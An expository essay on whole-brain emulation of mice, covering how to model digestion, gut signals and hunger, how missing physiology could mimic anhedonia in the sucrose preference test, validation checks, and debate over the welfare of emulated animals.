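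A drinking bout at a 1% sucrose bottle delivers about 0.1 mg of sugar, half of it glucose. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the sugar leaves the stomach in 10 minutes, which makes k about 0.07 per minute. At 450 bouts in 12 hours, the next bout begins 1.6 minutes later on average. By then, glucose from the first bout is still entering the intestine at about 90% of its initial rate. If the mouse's second bout is at the water bottle, and it attributes the gut signal to the bottle it just used, it will credit the water nearly as much as the sugar.

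This overlap may be one reason living mice take a day or more to learn to prefer sugar to an equally sweet drink. It also means a builder could easily make learning too simple. If half the sugar left the stomach in one minute instead of ten, the rate would fall to about 33% before the next bout, and the signal would be much easier to match with the right bottle. The emulated mouse might then score higher than a living one only because its stomach emptied too fast. Real mice drink in clusters, so the gaps between bouts vary widely, but the emptying time would still matter.

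Absorption adds a second stage. If I is the glucose in the intestine and a is the fraction the gut absorbs each minute, then:

dI/dt = k × G − a × I

Glucose then enters the portal vein at a rate of a × I. Diabetes researchers use chains of equations like these to predict people's blood glucose after a meal. A mouse version would need its own constants.

At the usual 1% sucrose concentration, blood glucose would change very little after each bout. A mouse has about 2 ml of blood, which contains roughly 3 mg of glucose. One bout adds at most 0.05 mg, or less than 2%, over many minutes. A bout of the same size at 27% sucrose could add as much as 45%. A detailed model of blood glucose therefore seems worthwhile for experiments with concentrated sugar, but would do little to help an emulated mouse tell 1% sucrose from water.

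Hunger is also simple to approximate in a test without food. The sugar bottle supplies so little energy that a mouse's hunger depends almost entirely on the time since its last meal, so the model could use a clock in place of most of the mouse's metabolism. If the cage contains chow, the emulated mouse must be able to eat it, and the model must track the energy the mouse takes in and uses. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that researchers have already used simulated bodies to estimate the energy an animal spends on a recorded movement, so such bodies might help track energy use.

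### Reward as a return to the body's set points

In a perfect emulation, the copied circuits would make sugar more valuable to a hungry mouse as soon as they received the right hormones. A less complete emulation would need a rule for this, such as the one Keramati and Gutkin propose. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, combines homeostasis (the regulation of the body's internal state) with the standard theory of how animals learn from reward.

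In this theory the body's state, H, consists of regulated quantities such as glucose level and temperature. Each has a current level, h, and a set point, h*. An animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together:

D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and the constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If a drink changes the state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

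r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With a single energy variable, a set point of 100, and n and m both equal to 1, drive is the distance between the energy level and the set point. At a level of 90, a drink that raises the level by 2 reduces the distance from 10 to 8, for a reward of 2. At a level of 100, the same drink raises the level 2 units past the set point, for a reward of −2. In an emulated mouse with no metabolism, the level would stay fixed, so the drink would not change the distance and the reward would be 0.

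Simple distance doesn't capture the effect of hunger, because a drink worth 2 gives the same reward at a level of 90 as at 98. Keramati and Gutkin solve this by making n larger than m and both larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, drive for a single variable is the square of the distance, so the drink gives a reward of 36 at a level of 90 but only 4 at 98.

The same constants make needs interfere with each other. If the mouse at 90 is also 10 units short of water, the sugar in the drink is worth about 23 instead of 36. This fits the evidence that thirsty animals need a stronger sucrose solution before they prefer it to water.

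Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that discounts future rewards gets the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to its set points over time. An emulation without a body has nothing to keep stable, so this justification for seeking reward no longer applies, although the mouse might still seek sugar out of habit.

Digestion is slow, yet dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. The theory therefore assumes that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste and other sensations in the mouth. If K̂ is this estimate, the reward becomes:

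r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The food's actual effect, K, still determines how the body's state changes. Food delivered into a vein has no taste, so K̂, the effect predicted from taste, is 0 and the food gives no reward, although it reduces hunger. Saccharin gives reward without reducing hunger, because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that it doesn't provide.

Keramati and Gutkin support this part of the theory with an older experiment. Thirsty animals first learned to press a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or straight into the stomach. Only the animals that received water by mouth learned to use the yellow key. In related tests, how much water animals took before stopping depended on the total they received by both routes. The reward seemed to come from water in the mouth, while fullness depended on how much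 reached the stomach.

Estimating reward from taste changes what happens when the energy level is frozen. Suppose an emulated mouse estimates that each sugary drink would add 2 to its energy level. With simple distance and the level stuck at 90, every drink gives a reward of 2 and the mouse never becomes full. With the level stuck at 100, every drink gives −2, so the mouse would learn to avoid the sugar and score below 50%. Two copies of the same mouse, one made before a meal and one after, could therefore get opposite results without any difference in mood.

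Fed mice do not usually avoid sugar, which is a problem for the theory. Tan and colleagues' mice had chow throughout the experiment and still learned to prefer glucose to an equally sweet sweetener. If taste alone determined K̂, the two drinks should have been about equally rewarding. Mice also learn from glucose infused into the stomach, even though they have no taste from which to estimate its value. Keramati and Gutkin say only that food delivered this way is unrewarding "in some cases".

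A natural fix is to let the gut's sensors contribute to K̂. This would explain why mice prefer MDG, which activates the glucose sensor without supplying energy, much as saccharin activates the sweet receptor without supplying energy. It would also explain why C57BL/6 mice do not learn to prefer fructose, which supplies energy but does not activate the glucose sensor.

The repair still doesn't explain why a sated mouse should find glucose rewarding, because at the set point, a higher estimate of a drink's energy makes the drink more punishing. Mice with free access to chow may often be slightly below their set point, which could account for some of the preference. But Onimus and colleagues found that a sweet, fatty solution infused into the stomach raised dopamine in mice with an intact vagus whether or not they were hungry.

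Keramati and Gutkin's model has a term, T, that could help explain why glucose in the gut rewards a sated animal. They added T to explain overeating. It is a bonus for very palatable food that does not depend on the body's needs, and in their simulations, animals with access to such food settled above their set point. T could explain the glucose reward only if part of the bonus came from the gut instead of from flavour. That is possible, but a builder free to choose T could produce almost any sucrose preference score.

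Later researchers have extended the framework. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the need for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to nutrition over longer periods. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds a model of how the body's state changes the value of something the animal has already learned about. An emulated mouse would need to adjust learned values in this way if the original mouse had learned about sugar while hungry and the emulation took the test while full.

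### Four ways to supply the signals

The simplest design would give the emulated mouse taste signals from its tongue but no signals from the rest of its digestive system. This mouse would probably prefer 1–2% sucrose to water in a short test, just as mice with silenced gut neurons prefer weak glucose. It could not become full, get hungrier overnight, or learn to prefer sugar to an equally sweet sugar substitute. Its preference might also fade over several days if its synapses could change, and it might be unwilling to work for sugar.

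Builders could instead record the vagus nerve of a living mouse during the test and replay the recording into the emulated brainstem. This would supply realistic baseline activity, including any effects of stress or illness on the gut. But unlike the effects of the clozapine in Tan and colleagues' drinks, the replayed signals would not depend on what the emulated mouse chose. The two mice would drink at different times, so the living mouse's response to sugar could arrive while the emulated mouse was drinking water and teach it to prefer the water.

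The recording would also have to separate the activity of individual fibres, because few vagal fibres respond to glucose and a recording from the whole nerve mixes their activity with that of thousands of others. The builders would then have to match each fibre's recording to the right ending in the emulated brainstem.

A third design would calculate the vagal signal from what the emulated mouse swallows. The stomach equation already provides most of what this needs:

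Firing rate of glucose fibres = baseline + gain × k × G (about 5 seconds earlier)

Each swallow of sucrose adds to G, while water and sweetener add nothing. If its synapses worked properly, this mouse could learn to prefer sugar to sweetener and could relearn the bottles' positions after a swap. It would need separate rules for stomach stretch and hunger. *Breaking the jar* argues that modellers can divide the nervous system at its bottlenecks, such as the cells that carry all visual signals out of the retina, and model each side at a different level of detail. The vagus is only a partial bottleneck, because some gut signals reach the brain through spinal nerves and the blood.

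This design's weakness is that the mouse could respond only to what its builders had anticipated. Without a rule for MDG, it would treat MDG as water or an ordinary sweetener. A spoiled solution would never make it ill, and a drug that acted on the intestine would have no effect. The builders could also adjust the gain until the sucrose preference score looked normal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a related problem in models of the cortex, where different combinations of parameters can produce similar activity. Slow stomach emptying with fast learning might likewise give the same score as fast emptying with slow learning. It would be safer to set the gain and emptying time from measurements of living mice and leave the preference score out of the tuning.

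The most ambitious design is a full physiological model, with a stomach, intestine, liver, pancreas and fat stores that exchange signals with the brain. It could respond to fasting, a change of diet or a drug without a special rule for each. In principle, it could also reproduce ways in which the body affects mood. But it would have many more parameters to set, and mistakes in one organ would affect the others. A model of the animal's own organs would also leave out bacteria, which can affect the test result. In Siopi and colleagues' experiment, bacteria from stressed mice lowered the sucrose preference of healthy ones.

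For the sucrose preference test alone, the third design is probably the best choice, with a hunger clock and some recorded or random baseline activity. A full model would add little at 1–2% sucrose, where post-ingestive reward seems weak. A taste-only mouse might get a similar score, but nobody could tell whether the missing signals had affected that score.

Whether injected signals can replace a body more generally is in dispute. Zanichelli and colleagues compare embodiment to a cochlear implant, which replaces part of the ear by stimulating the auditory nerve. They also report the argument that people can lose limbs, organs, cochleas or retinas without losing their identity or core memories, so a simulated body might only need to provide working inputs and outputs. Tan and colleagues' clozapine experiment supports this view in one narrow case, because activating the right brainstem neurons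 was enough to create a preference.

The opposing argument is that hormones, metabolites and other body chemistry constantly affect the brain's state, so a faithful emulation may need to reproduce them. This argument is stronger for a test of mood, because even people who locate identity in the brain accept part of it. They distinguish lasting memories and personality from passing states such as mood fluctuations, which they attribute mainly to the rest of the body. An emulated mouse given only a few injected signals might therefore keep its original's memories and habits, including a learned liking for sugar, but have a very different mood.

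## Telling anhedonia from missing physiology in an emulation

An emulated mouse with a low sucrose preference score may be anhedonic, or it may lack a signal or an ability that living mice have. The score alone often can't distinguish these causes, but they should affect other behaviour in different ways, so a few extra tests could narrow them down. The causes would still be hard to separate fully, because a missing bodily signal might itself make the mouse anhedonic.

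### Six faults and their likely effects

The table covers six faults, each occurring alone. It assumes that the builders copied a mouse with no experience of sugar, then offered the emulation 1% sucrose and water without swapping the bottles. The choice between sugar and sweetener uses the stronger solutions that Tan and colleagues used. An A marks a prediction based on animal data, and an I marks one inferred from other evidence.

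| Fault | Sucrose over water, first minutes | Sucrose over water, after 48 hours | Sugar over sweetener | Non-food reward | ρ or α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sweet taste | None (A) | None (A) | Develops (A) | Normal (I) | ρ near 1 (I) |
| No gut glucose signal | Present (A) | Present for a day (A), may then fade (I) | Does not develop (A) | Normal (I) | ρ the same or slightly lower (I) |
| No baseline vagal input | Present (I) | Present for a day (A), then uncertain | Probably does not develop (A, disputed) | Weaker (A) | ρ the same or slightly lower (I) |
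| No plasticity | Longer sucrose bouts, no favourite bottle (I) | As in the first minutes (I) | Does not develop (I) | No new place preference (I) | α near 0 (I) |
| Frozen energy state | Stronger in a copy of a hungry mouse than of a fed one (I) | No change as time passes (I) | Develops (I) | Little change (I) | ρ higher if hungry, lower if fed (A) |
| Anhedonia, all inputs intact | Little change (A) | Lower (A) | Weaker (I) | Weaker (A, disputed) | ρ lower (A) |

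Even the predictions marked A come from animals that only resemble the emulation. Most of the evidence about a silent vagus comes from vagotomised mice, which still had spinal nerves and sugar in their blood. A silent vagus carries no glucose signal, so an emulation with one should not learn to prefer sugar to sweetener, just as mice with silenced vagal neurons did not. Vagotomised animals could still learn to prefer a flavour paired with glucose, but an emulation without spinal nerves or blood would have no other route for the glucose signal. The tests were also shorter than 48 hours, with stressed mice given 12 hours with the bottles and vagotomised mice 24.

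An emulated mouse that cannot learn could still score well on the sucrose preference test. Suppose it visits the two bottles equally often, but the taste of sugar keeps it licking for 30 licks per bout, compared with 10 for water. Its preference is then 75%, both in the first hour and two days later. Counting bouts would reveal the fault, because the mouse would never start to choose the sugar bottle more often. Fitting the learning model would not give a meaningful ρ for this mouse, because with an α of 0 both bottles keep their starting value of zero whatever ρ is.

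A mouse that cannot taste sweetness and an anhedonic mouse could both score low on a sucrose preference test after 48 hours. But the mouse that cannot taste sweetness should still come to prefer concentrated sugar to sweetener, and should still favour a place where it has used a running wheel. The anhedonic mouse should care less about the wheel. A mouse with a silent vagus should also care less about the wheel, but its sucrose preference should be normal.

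Verharen and colleagues recommend combining the sucrose preference test with others, such as lever pressing or brain stimulation that the animal triggers itself. Brain stimulation would be especially useful in an emulation because a lever press could activate the simulated dopamine neurons directly, which would test the mouse's response to reward without involving its tongue or gut.

In practice, an emulation would probably have several faults at once. One with a simulated tongue but nothing below the neck would lack the gut glucose signal, all vagal activity and any change in hunger. Its results might not match any row of the table, and the builders would have to fix one fault at a time, repeating the tests after each fix.

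### Separating poor learning from low value

Poor learning and placing little value on sugar can produce the same sucrose preference score. Verharen and colleagues distinguished the two by silencing prefrontal neurons at different points in the test. The same method would work for any manipulation an observer can switch on partway through.

Suppose the observer suspects that a simulated stress hormone makes the mouse anhedonic. The mouse has a ρ of 2 and an α of 0.05, its bouts are long, and it forgets nothing. After many bouts without the hormone, it chooses sucrose 73% of the time. If the hormone then lowers ρ to 1, each sucrose bout moves the value of the sucrose bottle 5% of the remaining distance towards 1. After 20 such bouts, the value has dropped from 2 to about 1.36, and the mouse chooses sucrose 59% of the time. If the hormone lowers α to 0 instead, the values stop changing and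 the mouse keeps choosing sucrose 73% of the time.

If the observer adds the hormone at the start, both mice choose sucrose 50% of the time, so the test cannot tell them apart. With an emulation, the observer could save the trained mouse's state and start every version of the experiment from it, which is impossible with a living animal.

### Checks to run before interpreting a low score

An unstressed emulation should first behave like an unstressed mouse. In Verharen and colleagues' 12-hour test without food, the average sucrose preference was 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Under the same conditions, a score of 85% from an emulation would be unremarkable, but 65% would be nearly four standard deviations below average.

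Matching the final preference score is not enough, because a program that chose bottles at random with the right odds could do the same. The emulation should also begin by sampling both bottles, shift towards the sugar over several hours, and lick for longer at the sugar bottle. SweetiePy, a program from Verharen and colleagues, estimates ρ, α and η from the times of individual licks, and it should work as well on simulated licks as on real ones. The builders could then test the emulation with changes they had not used to tune it. Adding chow to the cage should lower ρ, and adding quinine to the water should raise it.

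The next check is whether the emulation learns from the right sugars. Tan and colleagues first gave each mouse 100 brief choices between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K. They then made it take 500 licks of each drink on its own, twice, so that it knew both. After 36 more hours of choices, they compared its last 100 choices with its first 100. Given the same procedure, an emulated C57BL/6 mouse should come to prefer glucose and MDG, but not fructose, to the sweetener.

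A simulated gut with an SGLT1 sensor would produce this pattern almost by design, so passing would mainly confirm that the gut signal reaches the circuits that learn. Mannose, another sugar that supplies energy but that SGLT1 does not carry, would be a useful extra test. Tan and colleagues found that mice did not develop a preference for it. Galactose would be harder to simulate correctly because living animals learn less from it than its effect on the vagus would suggest. A simple gut model would probably make it too rewarding.

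The builders should then switch off the gut's glucose signal. Mice with silenced cNST neurons still preferred sugar to water but did not come to prefer sugar to sweetener, and the emulation should do the same. If its preference for sugar over water also collapsed, it would be relying on its gut more than a living mouse does, probably because its taste circuits were too weak. If it still came to prefer sugar to sweetener, either the signal had not been reaching the learning circuits or the emulation had some other way to identify sugar. Silencing the whole vagus should also make the emulated mouse less willing to work for food and less attracted to a place where it has run on a wheel.

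These results need a comparison with living mice of the same strain, sex, age and feeding schedule. The original mouse would be the closest match, but making the emulation would probably destroy its brain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes this about brain scanning for human emulation. If the builders tested the mouse before the scan, the emulation would remember the sugar. Testing closely related mice would avoid this problem, since mice within a laboratory strain are nearly identical genetically.

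Handling could also distort the comparison. Verharen and colleagues cite a study in which mice consumed less sucrose when researchers picked them up by the tail, as is standard practice. An emulated mouse would not be handled, so it might look healthier than living mice only because of how researchers had picked them up. Running the emulation 25 times would average out chance in one mouse's choices, but it would not show how much mice differ from one another, as testing 25 mice would.

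If the emulation passes these checks, the cleanest way to look for a change within it is to save it, run two copies for four simulated weeks, and stress only one. Both copies would keep the same rules for stomach emptying, gut signals and hunger. If the stressed copy then had a lower ρ, an unchanged α and less interest in rewards other than food, the likely cause would be a change in its brain. Any physiology missing from one copy would be missing from the other, so it could not explain the difference by itself.

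Stress affects living animals partly through bodily changes, such as weight loss or altered gut bacteria, and a fixed simulated body would exclude those effects. If the stressed and unstressed copies behaved alike, the same stress might still harm a living mouse. The comparison also could not detect anhedonia if the unstressed copy already scored 50%, because it would have no preference for stress to reduce.

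### Missing physiology can cause real anhedonia

Missing physiology and anhedonia could both be present, although the checks so far treat them as rival explanations. Onimus and colleagues found that vagotomy weakened the drive for several kinds of reward, apparently by changing the reward system itself. Dopamine neurons in the VTA received weaker excitatory input. Cells in the nucleus accumbens, a target of those neurons, had fewer dendritic spines, the tiny projections where many synapses form. Hanging by the tail, a stressful event that normally triggers dopamine release, also triggered less of it.

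If an emulation with a silent vagus lost interest in rewards in the same way, it would fit the definition of anhedonia, which does not depend on the cause. People with Parkinson's disease can be anhedonic, and their loss of interest is no less real because their dopamine neurons are dying. Similarly, a lack of vagal input could explain the emulated mouse's anhedonia but would not rule it out.

The cause still matters for some purposes. A laboratory that used this mouse to test antidepressants would be studying the effects of a silent vagus, and those may respond to different drugs than stress-induced anhedonia does. The result would also not be evidence that the original mouse was anhedonic. But the emulation's welfare, assuming it can feel anything, depends on whether it is in a bad state now.

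Some missing inputs would have narrower effects. A mouse that could not taste sweetness would lose one source of pleasure but might enjoy everything else as before. Testing the response to a non-food reward therefore helps distinguish the loss of one reward from a loss of interest in rewards in general.

Vagotomised mice may not be anhedonic in the strict sense. They behaved normally when food took little effort to get, so they may want rewards less without enjoying them less. Verharen and colleagues note that some researchers count problems with motivation and learning as part of anhedonia, while others reserve the word for a loss of pleasure. Under the narrower definition, the evidence that losing vagal signals causes anhedonia is weak.

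The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a broader version of the argument in 2003, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. He expected the first conscious machines to have many functional deficits and argued that they would experience them. He compared building such machines to engineering infants with cognitive and emotional disabilities for research. An emulated mouse without vagal input would be a fairly specific example of what worried him.

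### What restoring the missing input would show

Builders could test whether missing vagal input explains an emulation's anhedonia by giving it realistic vagal activity. If its interest in rewards quickly returned, the missing input had probably been keeping it anhedonic. The recovery would not show that the anhedonia had been unreal, just as relief from aspirin does not show that a headache was unreal.

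Recovery would not completely settle the cause either. Onimus and colleagues cite a study in which stimulating the vagus through the skin of the ear increased people's drive to work for rewards other than food. Extra vagal activity might therefore increase motivation even if a lack of it was not the original problem. The builders should restore activity only to the level of a healthy mouse, and also give the same increase to a healthy emulation. If both improved equally, the treatment would seem to be raising motivation generally rather than correcting a deficit.

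A failure to recover would be harder to interpret. The artificial signal might be wrong, or the anhedonia might have another cause. If the emulation's synapses can change, weeks without vagal input might also have altered its reward circuits, as apparently happened in the vagotomised mice, and the circuits might need time to recover. If its synapses are fixed, such lasting damage is impossible, so the other two explanations become more likely.

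It would be better to supply vagal input from the start of the simulation. The copied brain would have come from a mouse with a working vagus, so its synapses should at first reflect normal input.

### Sandberg's principle and its critics

None of these tests can establish whether an emulated mouse feels anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed a "principle of analogy" for how people should treat virtual animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, it is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is too. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system.

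One objection is that no simulation can feel. In Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares a virtual animal to a simulated waterfall, which is not wet. On this view, a program can imitate a mouse in pain perfectly without anything being in pain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replies that behaviour should count as evidence of feeling, and the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman tends to agree. But behaviour alone is a poor guide here, since a program that picks bottles at random can pass the sucrose preference test. A better reply to Harnad is that an emulation also copies the causes of the behaviour. His comparison may not apply to minds if having a mind depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of.

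Others doubt that condition. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on the hardware of neurons, perhaps on how they convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might have to copy processes inside each neuron to be conscious. This would make feeling less likely in a model built from simple neurons but would not rule it out, so Sandberg's principle would still apply, since it requires only that feeling be possible.

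Critics also complain that the principle is vague. In *Ethics of brain emulation*, an online discussion of a draft of Sandberg's paper, one commenter objected that the draft never defined suffering. Another quoted its warning against either ascribing suffering to software or denying it too confidently. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* notes the same uncertainty about consciousness in general, since nobody knows what it is or how to test for it. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it also means no experiment could show that the caution was unnecessary.

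The most practical objection to strict protection for virtual animals, raised in Harvard Political Review, is that it might encourage scientists to continue experimenting on real ones, whose capacity to suffer is much less in doubt. But researchers could run thousands of virtual animals where they now use dozens of living ones, so if emulations can suffer, a mistake about one could be repeated on a very large scale.

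An incomplete emulation, such as a mouse without vagal input, could be in a worse state than the original animal ever was, so treating it exactly like the original might not protect it enough. Sandberg made a similar point about people, telling Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations and that we would have a duty to care for them.

His suggested precautions could also interfere with the sucrose preference test. Morphine, for example, relieves pain but also increases dopamine release, so a virtual version might change the mouse's response to sugar. Leaving out the pain system would make the emulation differ from a living mouse in one more way. A laboratory that took either precaution would need to repeat its checks.

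### What to do when the test is uninformative

If an emulation fails the checks, its sucrose preference score is not evidence about its mood. Under Sandberg's principle, the observer should then assume that the mouse could be in any mental state a living mouse could be in, including misery. This doesn't mean misery is likely, so a 50% score from a mouse with no simulated gut should neither alarm nor reassure the observer.

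A sensible first step would be to supply the missing signals. This would help if their absence was causing distress, and would waste only some work if the mouse felt nothing. Meanwhile, the laboratory could save and pause the emulation, since a paused emulation presumably experiences nothing. Four weeks of simulated stress might also cause real suffering, so researchers should not begin it until the other checks have shown that they could interpret the result.

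Researchers could ask a human emulation whether it was in pain, and Sandberg thinks its answer would be the first philosophically useful evidence. A mouse cannot answer, and Chomanski suspects that consciousness would be even harder to establish in animal emulations than in human ones. He also reports the worry that engineering errors could cause unnoticed suffering.

### Why a normal score would not rule out distress

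A mouse can show a normal sucrose preference and still have serious problems. Vagotomised mice scored normally despite a weaker drive for other rewards, and so did restrained males that were learning more slowly. The test also does not measure pain or fear, and a frightened mouse that still drank would probably choose the sweeter bottle.

An emulation could be in distress without being able to show it. One commenter in the discussion of Sandberg's draft pointed out that anyone who insists on visible behaviour as proof of suffering would have to disregard paralysed people. Similarly, if the builders connected only the circuits for walking and licking to the simulated body, the mouse would have few ways to show distress.

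In some cases distress might even raise the score. Suppose the builders copied a hungry mouse and froze its energy state. Hunger makes sugar more attractive, so the emulation would probably show a strong and lasting preference for the sugar bottle. It would look unusually healthy, but it might be drinking so much because nothing it swallowed could relieve its hunger.
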